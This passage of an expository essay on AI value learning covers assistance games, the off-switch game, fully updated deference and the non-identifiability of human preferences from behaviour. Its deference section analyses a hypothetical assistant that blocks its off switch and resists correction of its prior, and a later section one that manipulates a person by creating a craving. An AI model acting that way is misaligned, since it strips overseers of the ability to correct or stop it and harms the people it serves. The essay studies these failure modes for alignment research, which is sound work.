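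The Choquet integral is the lowest expected utility that any distribution in this set gives. Here the worst case adds all of the missing 0.2 to the continuation with a utility of 2, for a total of $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 2 = 6$. For utilities that are never negative, the general formula is

$$\int_0^{\infty} \nu(u \ge b)\, db$$

where $\nu(u \ge b)$ is the probability that the mixture gives to a utility of at least $b$. In the example it is 1 up to $b = 2$, because both continuations are worth at least that much, and 0.5 from there to 10. The integral is therefore $2 + 8 \times 0.5 = 6$. A third option is to ignore the programs that have stopped and rescale the other probabilities to add up to 1, which gives $5.6/0.8 = 7$.

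Whether the end of a history means death or ignorance can change what the agent does. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the agent chooses at every step between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a risky action with a reward of 2. Each time it takes the risky action, there is a one-half chance that the history ends before the reward arrives. With discount factors of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always acting safely is worth 1. Always taking the risk is worth 2/3 if the end of the history means death. If it means ignorance and no possible reward is below 1, even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. Always taking the risk is then worth 4/3, so the agent should take it. The two interpretations agree if rewards are never negative and can be 0, because the worst continuation then gives no reward, as in death.

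Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous. Roughly, continuity means that events far enough in the future can change the utility only slightly. Suppose instead that an agent earns $1 - 1/t$ for first pressing a button at step $t$, with no discounting. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing, so there is no optimal policy.

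Wyeth and Hutter also show that the Choquet integral has an advantage for computability. If a computer can approximate a continuous utility function from below, the Choquet integral lets it do the same for the value of the best policy. It can calculate lower bounds that rise towards the true value, as with $M(x)$ in Solomonoff induction. This can fail under the death interpretation, for example when rewards can be negative. The result does not give us a practical way to find the best policy, and Wyeth and Hutter note that it does not directly improve the known approximations to AIXI. They also concede that ignorance does not by itself justify planning for the worst case.

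### A game with a shared payoff

Dewey's learner and the generalised AIXI both treat Ruth as part of the environment. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also called an assistance game, makes her a second player. It fits three principles that *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

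*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot share one reward function, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $s$ is the state of the world, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the human's and robot's actions, and $\theta$ is a parameter describing what the human wants. Only the human knows $\theta$, but both players know the prior probability of each possible value. At every step they see the state, choose their actions and receive the same reward. The robot therefore works for the human's reward without copying her desires. If she wants coffee every morning, the robot should learn to make it for her but should not want coffee itself.

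The shared payoff also gives the human a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, the two players make paperclips, worth $\theta$ each, and staples, worth $1 - \theta$ each. The human first makes two items in any combination, then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52. If the human considered only her own turn, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that expected this would infer only that $\theta$ is above one half, and if it had considered all values equally likely beforehand, it would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she instead made one of each to show that she likes them about equally, her items would be worth 0.04 less, but a robot that understood the signal would make 50 of each, worth 50. Acting optimally in isolation is therefore not always the best way to teach, although most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that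 people act this way.

Games in which two players have different private information are generally very hard to solve, even when the players want the same thing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this one reduces to a planning problem for a single agent. The agent is an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see but does not know $\theta$. At each step the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule, such as "make two paperclips if $\theta$ is above 0.55". The human applies the rule to her private value of $\theta$, and the coordinator learns about $\theta$ from what she does. The coordinator's task is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem where part of the state is hidden. With 100 world states and 10 possible values of $\theta$, it has 1,000 states. The coordinator knows as much about $\theta$ as the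 robot does, so there is an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the robot's beliefs about $\theta$.

This is much easier than the general two-player problem, but still hard. If the human has three actions and $\theta$ has 10 possible values, the coordinator must choose among $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ rules at each step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remove this exponential factor without losing optimality. Because the human has full information, their method can work out her response for each value of $\theta$ without searching through all the rules. It also allows for humans who are not perfectly rational. In the larger problems they could then solve, the human still taught the robot, and the robot took this into account when interpreting her actions.

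In an assistance game, the human's policy supplies the rule that Dewey left unspecified. If the robot knows how the human would act for each value of $\theta$, it can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how probable each value is once she has acted. The theory derives her policy by assuming that the two players coordinate perfectly before the game starts. A robot that expects Ruth to teach will misread her actions if she is only half asleep, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a real system would also have to deal with failures of coordination.

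### Why the learner asks, and when it stops

Suppose Ruth's assistant assigns a probability of 0.6 to a utility function on which she wants to catch the bus, and 0.4 to one on which she wants to sleep. It can wake her or leave her alone. The right action is worth +1 and the wrong one −1. It can also ask her which she wants, which disturbs her a little and lowers the utility by 0.1. Assume for now that she always answers correctly.

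| Choice | If she wants the bus (0.6) | If she wants to sleep (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wake her | +1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Leave her alone | −1 | +1 | −0.2 |
| Ask, then act | +0.9 | +0.9 | 0.9 |

The assistant asks because asking is worth 0.7 more than acting on its best guess. It needs no separate instruction to be modest or to respect Ruth's opinion. If $p$ is the probability of the likelier utility function, acting at once is worth $2p - 1$, so asking is better as long as $p$ is below 0.95. Once Ruth has answered, $p$ is 1. Acting is now worth 1 and asking again only 0.9, so the assistant stops asking, which is sensible if it has understood her correctly.

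Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, apply the same reasoning to switching a robot off. The robot has three choices. It can carry out an action directly, bypassing the human, it can switch itself off, or it can announce the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. The action has a utility of $U_a$, which the human knows and the robot does not, and switching off is worth 0. If $\pi^H(U_a)$ is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, the robot's incentive to wait for her decision is

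$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi^H(U_a)\,U_a] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U_a], 0\}$$

A rational human allows the action when it is good for her and prevents it when it is bad. If the assistant plans to wake Ruth but gives her the chance to switch it off first, it gets +1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. Waiting is worth 0.6, compared with 0.2 for waking her directly and 0 for switching itself off, so $\Delta$ is 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that $\Delta$ is never negative with a rational human, and is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could be either good or bad. Waiting helps because the human's decision depends on $U_a$. Waiting to see whether lightning turned the robot off would never be better than the best of the other choices if lightning were equally likely to do so whether the action was good or bad.

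The result changes if people make mistakes. Suppose Ruth makes the wrong decision about the switch 10 per cent of the time, whichever utility function is true. If the assistant thinks that waking her is right with probability $p$, and $p$ is at least one half, letting her decide is worth $p - 0.1$ and waking her directly is worth $2p - 1$. It should therefore let her decide only while $1 - p$, its chance of being wrong, is greater than her error rate. It lets her decide when $p$ is 0.6 but not when $p$ is 0.97. Even if it then sees her reach for the switch, Bayes' theorem lowers $p$ only from 0.97 to 0.78, so waking her is still worth about 0.56, while stopping is worth 0. If it were completely certain, it would treat any objection as a mistake.

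Sometimes a robot should overrule the person. The paper's example is an autonomous car driving a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. For a robot whose belief about $U_a$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot{\pi}^H] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

where $\dot{\pi}^H$ measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its utility rises, and $C$ is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. The incentive to defer therefore grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how well her decisions follow her interests. The term that they subtract is the loss the robot would expect if it were switched off at random.

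Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches what the evidence supports, so designers can't just make it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty makes the robot more likely to wait but less useful, and the loss in usefulness grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

Later papers make the game theory more precise. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the robot's uncertainty as a move by Nature, which draws $U_a$ at random before play begins. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* objects that this approach models an irrational human as someone who minimises her own utility. In its signalling game, a robot still has less reason to defer if it knows the human is irrational and is too certain of what she wants.

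### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention an important limitation of their game. The human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information about her utility. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed from those sources, and then decide for itself whether to act.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference, starts from this possibility. Suppose Ruth would do moderately well without the assistant, so that switching it off is now worth 0.5. Waking her immediately is still worth 0.2. But the assistant could block the switch, watch her until it knows what she wants, and then act, which is worth 0.9 after deducting 0.1 for the watching. It would therefore block the switch while it is still uncertain, because it expects to learn more later. Uncertainty gives it a reason to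 get information from Ruth, but it may be able to do that without obeying her.

This would be harmless if the assistant were sure to learn the right utility function. But Ruth may want something else, such as never having an assistant decide when she gets up. If the assistant's prior gives this possibility zero probability, no evidence can raise it. The assistant will go on weighing the bus against sleep, and may become certain that one of them is what she wants. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a lay account of the dispute between MIRI and Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley, describes a hypothetical machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is uncertain about the colour and would try to get it right, but it has no doubts about the paperclips. The machine would also have reason to resist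 attempts to correct its prior, just as a machine with a fixed utility function would resist a new one.

Defenders of assistance games reply that the prior is at fault. If the prior includes the true utility function and the robot interprets evidence correctly, a fully informed robot will do what the human wants, and she loses nothing when it stops deferring. I think this is right, but people wanted an off switch partly to protect against mistakes in the design, including mistakes in the prior and in the rule for interpreting behaviour. A robot's uncertainty protects against these mistakes only if its hypotheses allow for them.

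The robot defers to people because it thinks that their decisions reflect the true utility function. If they do, it can learn from them. Making the robot believe that it can't learn anything more from watching people would therefore remove its reason to leave decisions to them.

Some defenders suggest that the comparison undervalues switching off, because Ruth could repair the assistant and restart it rather than manage alone forever. If this raises the value of switching off from 0.5 to 0.95, the assistant should allow it. However, the assistant calculates that value with its existing hypotheses. If it is already certain that she wants to catch the bus, it will assign little value to a repaired version that lets her sleep.

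A more modest defence is that a real robot may remain uncertain for a long time, and its deference is useful while it does. Researchers could use that time to improve their models of human error and preference before machines become much more capable. This defence is plausible for a household assistant that learns slowly and is easy to replace. It is less reassuring for a system that can predict that it will become certain, because it may have reason to resist being switched off long before then.

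## What remains undetermined when computing power and data are unlimited?

Dewey's learner and the assistance game both need a rule that connects Ruth's behaviour with what she wants. Christiano's "easy goal inference problem" is whether an idealised learner could succeed without being given such a rule. The learner has unlimited computing power and a table of what Ruth would do in every situation, and must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what she wants. Christiano considers the problem wide open, and very tough even when the person whose goals are being inferred makes simple decisions in a toy universe.

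The table already predicts Ruth perfectly, so better prediction cannot help, and a machine that followed the table would only imitate her. To do better than Ruth, the machine must treat some entries as mistakes and act differently there. The model of her errors determines which parts of her behaviour the machine keeps, so Christiano calls it "the main affair". Accuracy cannot help designers choose an error model, just as it could not help them choose between the two rules for interpreting Ruth's snoozing in Dewey's learner.

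Most existing error models treat a person as a rational agent plus random noise, which is probably not good enough for designing a city or running a company. Christiano doubts that people fit this description, and expects a model of human imperfections to be about as hard to write as a complete model of human behaviour. If anyone found a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, he thinks it would most likely be reproductive success, which is not what value learning is meant to find. Cognitive science might also show that "what the brain is optimising" is not well defined.

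### Every reward function fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann turned this difficulty into a theorem. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, with values between −1 and 1, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. Given the person's complete policy $\pi$, the learner has to find the pair. A pair is compatible with the policy if $p(R) = \pi$.

Suppose Ruth always picks tea when someone offers her tea or coffee. At least three quite different pairs are compatible with this.

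| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Ruth's choice | What a helpful machine would serve |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Rational: picks the higher reward | 1 | −1 | Tea | Tea |
| Anti-rational: picks the lower reward | −1 | 1 | Tea | Coffee |
| Indifferent: picks tea whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Tea | Either |

The proof of the first result needs only the indifferent planner. For any policy and any reward function, we can define a planner that ignores the reward function and returns that policy. Together, this planner and the reward function are compatible with the policy, so the policy doesn't rule out any reward function. Ruth might love coffee, hate both drinks, or care only about the colour of the cup.

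Asking Ruth what she wants does not settle the question, because the table already contains everything she would say, and the anti-rational pair accounts for that too. For any planner $p$, define $-p$ as the planner that reverses the sign of the reward function before using it, so that $-p(-R) = p(R)$. The two pairs therefore produce the same policy in every situation, including when the machine asks Ruth whether she likes tea and she says yes. Her answer is honest under the other pair, but under the anti-rational pair she misreports her wishes, just as she acts against them.

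Researchers already knew that inverse reinforcement learning has ambiguities. Adding 5 to every reward, or doubling every reward, changes neither the best policy nor the order of Ruth's preferences. Other ambiguities disappear once the learner has watched a rational person in enough different environments. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that ambiguity about the planner can remain no matter how many environments the learner observes. They compare it with David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

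### How much the machine could lose

A machine might still hope to find a cautious policy that does fairly well under every compatible reward function. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, had proved a limit on this for a slightly different problem, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to theirs. The limit concerns regret, the value that the machine loses by following its policy $\pi$ when the best available one would have earned more:

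$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R) = V^*_R - V^\pi_R$$

Here $V^\pi_R$ is the expected total reward from $\pi$, and $V^*_R$ is the total from the best policy. Reversing the sign of every reward reverses the sign of the total, so $V^\pi_{-R} = -V^\pi_R$. If we add the regrets under $R$ and $-R$, the terms that depend on the machine's policy cancel:

$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R) + \text{Reg}(\pi, -R) = V^*_R + V^*_{-R}$$

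The best policy for $-R$ is the worst one for $R$, so the right-hand side is the gap between the best and worst totals under $R$. This gap is also the greatest possible regret under $R$. The two regrets add up to the gap, so at least one of them must be at least half of it. Choosing the $R$ with the widest gap shows that every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the maximum.

Suppose the machine serves Ruth one drink a day for ten days, and that she values the right drink at 1 and the wrong one at −1. The best total is 10 and the worst is −10, so the greatest possible regret is 20. If the machine always serves tea, its regret is 0 if she likes tea and 20 if she likes coffee. If it alternates, its regret is 10 either way. No policy has a better worst case, and the machine can alternate without ever observing Ruth. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains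 a later, similar theorem that every policy loses at least half of the attainable value in the worst case when the set of possible rewards is uninformative. Its example is also an agent that can do no better than alternate between two states.

In Everitt and colleagues' version, the machine sees rewards that an unknown process may have corrupted. A household robot gets the maximum reward for standing in the shower because the water short-circuits its sensor, but for all it knows, the reward for baking cakes is the corrupt one. Everitt and colleagues do not find this surprising, since allowing every possible type of corruption removed any connection between the observed reward and the true one. In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, the planner corresponds to the corruption, and they likewise allowed every possible planner. The bound describes only the worst case. It does not imply that Ruth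 is likely to be anti-rational, and most people would dismiss that possibility at once, but they would have to use something other than her behaviour to do so.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists also face infinitely many theories that fit the data, and they usually prefer the simpler ones. A learner could do the same with planner–reward pairs by giving shorter ones more weight, as Solomonoff induction does with programs. This would help if the absurd pairs turned out to be long.

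Armstrong and Mindermann construct three degenerate pairs with short descriptions directly from Ruth's policy. The first combines the indifferent planner with a reward of zero for everything. The second combines a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever Ruth would do and 0 to everything else. The third reverses the signs of both the planner and the reward function in the second.

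Let $K(p, R)$ be the length of the shortest program that describes a pair. Any compatible pair contains the policy, since applying $p$ to $R$ produces it. We can therefore take the shortest program for any compatible pair, add an instruction to calculate the policy, and add a few more lines that build a degenerate pair out of the policy. If the additions take at most $c$ bits, then

$$K(p_{\text{degenerate}}, R_{\text{degenerate}}) \le K(p, R) + c$$

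for every compatible $(p, R)$, including the simplest one. The degenerate pairs are therefore always within $c$ bits of the minimum. By the same argument, $(-p, -R)$ is within $c$ bits of $(p, R)$, because the extra code only reverses two signs. Nor is there a general reason for the true pair to be the shorter of the two, as a program that searches for the highest number is about as long as one that searches for the lowest.

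The value of $c$ depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the correct description of Ruth, and in that language the theorem would be false in any useful sense. In ordinary prediction, such differences between languages matter less as data accumulate. Here, every compatible pair makes the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays the same however long the learner watches.

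The correct pair could still have the most weight if it were the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is not, because it has to record how far Ruth departs from rationality in each situation. In one experiment they cite, looking at the last digits of their social security numbers affected how much people offered for goods. A full account of this bias would have to explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it is in a particular person. People also disagree about what is rational, between and within cultures, and sometimes change their minds when somebody argues with them. So the correct pair seems to require choices that the policy alone does not settle. If those choices took 1,000 bits to specify and $c$ were 20, each degenerate pair would have at least $2^{980}$ times the weight of the correct one.

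This part of the argument is less secure than the rest. The draft that Armstrong and Mindermann submitted to the NeurIPS conference assumed the extra complexity in order to prove a theorem, and one reviewer objected that the assumption was strong and unjustified. Their reply convinced the reviewer, but in the published version they present the claim as a conjecture and support it with informal arguments. The result about reversed signs does not need the conjecture, because even if the correct pair were very simple, its exact opposite would be nearly as simple.

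The greedy pair also brings back Christiano's problem in another form. A machine that acted in Ruth's place and maximised the pair's reward function would receive a reward of 1 at each step by doing exactly what she would have done. So under a simplicity prior, one of the leading theories of Ruth's values implies that the machine should copy her.

### When the machine can change the person

The complete policy includes what Ruth would do after a manipulative advertisement, a threat or a drug. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, a preprint of the same work, consider how a learner could interpret this behaviour. Suppose an advertisement makes Ruth crave coffee. In one compatible pair, she remains rational and coffee is worth more to her after an advertisement. In another, her values are unchanged and the advertisement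 has made her worse at pursuing them.

A machine may exploit the first interpretation even if it thinks that interpretation is improbable. Suppose an ordinary day is worth 0.6 to Ruth, and the assistant can give her a craving that it can always satisfy. With the craving, the day is worth 1 if the craving counts as one of her values and 0.59 if it does not, because it distracts her slightly. If the probability that it counts is only 0.1, creating the craving has an expected value of $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.59 = 0.631$. This is more than 0.6, so the assistant creates it.

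The preprint defines an action as overriding a person's reward when it puts her in a situation where her own policy leads to high regret. This definition explains what is wrong with the advertisement only after someone has chosen the pair in which her values stayed the same. It also has the awkward consequence that, if Ruth is irrational to begin with, a machine can increase her reward by taking control and making her rational. The formalism has no notion of self-determination that would count against this.

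### Supplying the missing assumption

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that value learning needs normative assumptions, not that it is hopeless. These assumptions distinguish between pairs of planner and reward function that produce the same behaviour, so they cannot come from observing behaviour. In their example, a contestant in a spelling bee has to spell "normative", gets as far as N, O, A, swears, says that was wrong, goes red and looks at the floor. Without a normative assumption, we can infer nothing about what the contestant wanted. If we assume that embarrassment usually marks a failure to get what one wants, we can infer that the contestant wanted to spell the word correctly.

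The assumption that embarrassment is evidence about a person's rewards is easy to misuse. A machine that simply tried to minimise embarrassment might keep people away from spelling bees, or remove their sense of shame. People also couldn't label every instance of embarrassment by hand. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions will settle many cases. Simplicity becomes useful again here, because once shame counts as evidence about rewards, assuming that it means much the same thing each time is simpler than explaining every incident separately.

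People manage something like this every day, often agreeing on which of each other's actions were mistakes. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and were not learned from observation. This is some reason for optimism, because people, at least, already have usable assumptions. Researchers have proposed drawing on these assumptions through idealised deliberation or a model of the mind.

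Another approach considers only a few planners. Owain Evans and colleagues simulated agents who walk around a small town with vegetarian cafés, noodle shops and doughnut shops. Some agents are noisily rational, some unexpectedly give in to temptation when they pass a doughnut shop, and some foresee their own weakness and take another route. Each type may or may not know which restaurants are open, which makes six planners. The learner recovered the agents' preferences reasonably well, which Armstrong and Mindermann attribute to there being no anti-rational planner among the six. Even so, the learner could sometimes conclude only that either the agent's choices were very noisy or it didn't foresee its own temptation. The data narrowed down the combination of planner and reward more than the reward itself.

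Designers could instead let the machine learn the biases. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) tried a flexible planner that starts out noisily rational and then adapts to the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a promising first try, and say that one version assumes the true planner is close to noisily rational, while another assumes the machine can learn planners from supervised examples, which requires someone to already know the rewards in those examples. Both assumptions exclude the anti-rational Ruth before learning begins, as any successful method must.

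One can also redefine mistakes as rational behaviour under constraints. Perhaps Ruth snoozes because thinking takes time and effort, or because her habits suited the environment in which her ancestors lived. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this could in theory provide a prior over planners, but object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. A commenter on Christiano's post suggests avoiding the inference where it is uncertain and protecting the person's agency instead. That may be a sensible default, but the designer must then define agency and decide when a preference is too uncertain to act on.

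Researchers disagree about how much any of this matters in practice. One reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper noted that it contained no experiments with people. The reviewer added that researchers already knew about ambiguous rewards, and that the usual techniques still perform nearly as well as the people they learn from. A second reviewer rated the paper's quality and significance as excellent. A third thought that the regret bound added little to the work of Everitt and colleagues, but that the result about simplicity was new and important.

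The sceptical reviewer's objection holds for narrow tasks. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reports that Google Maps used 110 million trips to infer how travellers trade off time, distance, hills and scenery, and improved the quality of its routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Drivers mostly do try to reach their destinations, so assuming they are approximately rational introduces little error. The objection is weaker when a machine is supposed to outperform people at tasks where they make large, systematic errors, because performing nearly as well as they do is then not enough.

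### What the learner can recover if it knows the planner

Suppose that we grant the learner a planner. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1980s under the name of dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust's review compares their results with inverse reinforcement learning. Both fields often assume that a person chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the total value of taking the action now and choosing well afterwards. This is the noisily rational planner, also called Boltzmann-rational. Taking logarithms gives

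$$\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')$$

If Ruth now chooses tea 80 per cent of the time and coffee 20 per cent, tea is worth $\log 4$ (about 1.39) more to her than coffee. But we can't tell whether she enjoys both drinks or dislikes both. In general, behaviour determines only the differences between the values of actions in the same state. With 100 states and three actions in each, the learner has to infer 300 unknown rewards from only 200 independent probabilities, even if it already knows how Ruth discounts the future and what she expects to happen.

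The missing information can cause wrong predictions. Ruth leaves home and turns left to a tea stall or right to a coffee stall. Suppose drinking tea is worth 1 to her and nothing else matters. An observer could propose instead that turning left is worth 1 and the drinks are worth nothing. Leaving out discounting, both theories predict the same behaviour. If the stalls change places, she will turn right on the first theory and left on the second. Rawat and Rust give the general form of this ambiguity. For any function $h$ of the state, the reward

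$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')] - h(s)$$

leads to the same policy as $r$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $s'$ is the next state. In the example, $h$ is 1 at the tea stall and 0 elsewhere.

One remedy is an anchor, an action in each state whose reward the researcher already knows. For example, a study of people who read serial fiction sets the reward for giving up the story at zero. The anchors supply the 100 missing numbers in the earlier count, and the learner can then calculate all the other rewards. A wrong anchor is dangerous because the researcher cannot detect it from the fit. Rawat and Rust show that a researcher can always set each reward to the logarithm of the observed choice probability, which gives an estimate that reproduces the behaviour perfectly but is generally wrong.

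A second environment can also distinguish the theories. If the observer sees Ruth before and after the stalls change places, only one of the theories fits her behaviour both times. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments are enough to identify rewards up to a constant, provided that actions have sufficiently different consequences in them. The idealisation's unlimited data therefore remove this ambiguity, but only because the observer already assumes a noisily rational planner. If the observer also allowed for an anti-rational planner, an anti-rational Ruth with the opposite rewards would also walk to the tea stall in both environments.

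Economists can also infer what people believe by assuming what they want. A professional tennis player presumably wants to win, so economists have set the reward at 1 for winning and 0 for losing, and inferred what servers believe about their chances from where they aim. To infer rewards, economists often assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. Either assumption may be reasonable for a tennis match, but a full account of Ruth's values would have to separate her beliefs from her desires without knowing either in advance.

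Misspecification, an error in what the learner assumes about the person, does more harm in some cases than in others. If the learner thinks Ruth is twice as noisy as she is, it will estimate that tea is worth 2.77 more than coffee to her, when the true figure is 1.39, but it will still rank tea first. Her snoozing is a more harmful case. Snoozing is worth 1 to her at once, but it makes her miss the bus, which is a loss of 5. If she gives later consequences only a tenth of their weight, snoozing seems to her to be worth $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ more than getting up, so she usually snoozes. A learner that assumes a weight of nine tenths will explain the same behaviour by inferring that missing the bus is a loss of only 0.56, because $1 - 0.9 \times 0.56$ is also about 0.5. Observing more mornings will only make it more confident in this wrong figure, and it will let her sleep although she would lose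 4 overall.

Real people also change as they learn. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study a predictor that watches someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a new user of a film service. In one model, the person is a no-regret learner, whose average loss compared with the best choice shrinks towards zero. The predictor can find her favourite action by assuming that her latest choice is the best one, but it may never learn anything else about her preferences. If Ruth has chosen tea every day, she may care only for tea or like every drink equally, and any estimate will be far from at least one of these possibilities.

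In the other model, the person is Boltzmann-rational, and her own estimates of the rewards gradually become accurate. The predictor counts how often she chooses each action and takes logarithms, as with the 80 and 20 per cent above. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that its average error then goes to zero under suitable conditions, though more slowly if she rarely chooses some actions. The result requires a fixed convention for the sum of the rewards, and the predictor must know how noisy her choices are. In this model her occasional cups of coffee are informative because she would have chosen a worse drink less often, so she would reveal less if she never made a mistake.

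Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that Boltzmann rationality is a poor model of bounded human thought, since a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person needs perfect estimates of every action's value. Their noise parameter is also never negative. If it could be negative, the same choices could also come from a person with reversed rewards who prefers worse actions, and the guarantee would fail for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann gave.

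### The cost of reaching agreement

So far the learner has had the complete table of Ruth's behaviour. If it has to talk to her instead, the amount of communication needed is another limit that unlimited computing power does not remove. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, counts the messages that people and machines must exchange before they agree.

There are $N$ agents and $M$ objectives. Each objective gives a number between 0 and 1 to every state of some task, and a task has at most $D$ states. The agents start with different prior probabilities for these states. They take turns to send messages, such as their current estimate of an objective, and everyone rules out the states that do not fit what they have heard. They have agreed when their estimates of every objective are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, with a probability of failure of at most $\delta$.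 Nayebi proves that the number of messages they need is at most of the order of

$$MN^2D + \frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

For Ruth, one machine and one objective, this is of the order of $D + 1/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)$. It grows only in proportion to the number of states, but that number may be enormous. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe a task, it has $2^{100}$ states, or about $10^{30}$. Scott Aaronson proved earlier that two agents who start with the same prior need only about $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages, however many states there are. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.1, that is of the order of 1,000. Nayebi considers it unrealistic to assume that people and machines share a prior, and points out that assistance games implicitly assume this.

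An upper bound doesn't rule out a much shorter conversation, so Nayebi also proves a lower bound, and concludes that nothing can speed up agreement once the number of objectives or agents is exponentially large. The rough reason is that if there are a million unrelated objectives, nothing Ruth says about one helps with the others. If each message has a limited length, the conversation must therefore get longer as the number of objectives grows. A faster processor doesn't shorten it, because the processor can't calculate what Ruth has not yet told it.

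Nayebi's agents are fully rational, send messages without noise, and know at the start what information each of the others could have. Agreement should be harder in real conversations, which makes the lower bound more worrying. When Nayebi gives the agents limited computing power and noisy messages, they can still agree with high probability, but the resources they need grow exponentially with the size of the task and the numbers of agents and objectives.

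The requirement to agree closely on every objective, however, is demanding. A household assistant may need to agree with Ruth about only a few dozen things, and many of her preferences are related, so learning how she likes her tea suggests how she likes her coffee. Nayebi also looks for conditions that make alignment more feasible, including ways to avoid an explosion in the number of task states. The bound is therefore most serious for ambitious value learning, which tries to work out everything a person cares about. Agreement here also means only that Ruth's and the machine's estimates are close. If Ruth is mistaken about what would be good for her, she and the machine could exchange all the necessary messages and end up sharing her mistake.

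## Can values be defined through ideal deliberation or a model of the mind?

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour fits every reward function until someone adds a normative assumption. Their example of such an assumption, that embarrassment usually marks a failure, covers only a small part of life. Other researchers have looked for a single assumption that would cover all of it, so that nobody has to label Ruth's mistakes one by one. Some define what she wants as whatever she would conclude after thinking about it under good conditions. Others look for her values in the program her brain runs, or use her opinions about how people should interpret her to correct the interpretation.

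### Centuries to think it over

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the first approach indirect normativity. The encyclopedia entry *Indirect normativity* defines this as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) offered what he believed was the first precise goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

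His definition starts with detailed scans of one person's brain, say Ruth's. A brute-force search finds a program that explains the scans, and this program is the simulated Ruth. She has a terminal connected to an unlimited computer, so she can spend centuries working out what is good and simulate whole worlds to see how they turn out. When she finishes, she enters one number, and the AI's only goal is to make that number as high as possible.

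One number is enough because she can simulate the AI too. Suppose she would enter 0.9 if she found that the AI had relieved a famine and 0.2 if it had ignored one. An AI that can predict this has a reason to relieve the famine, so she never has to write her values down as a utility function. In *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, a shorter post about the same proposal, Christiano explains that she could even encourage the AI to replace itself with a different sort of agent.

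Nobody could run this program, but the AI does not have to. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the goal to "the number of primes less than $2^{2^{100}}$", which is easy to define and very hard to calculate exactly, though we can still tell that it is enormous. Similarly, the AI might infer that the simulated Ruth would give torture a low score long before it could work out her exact verdict.

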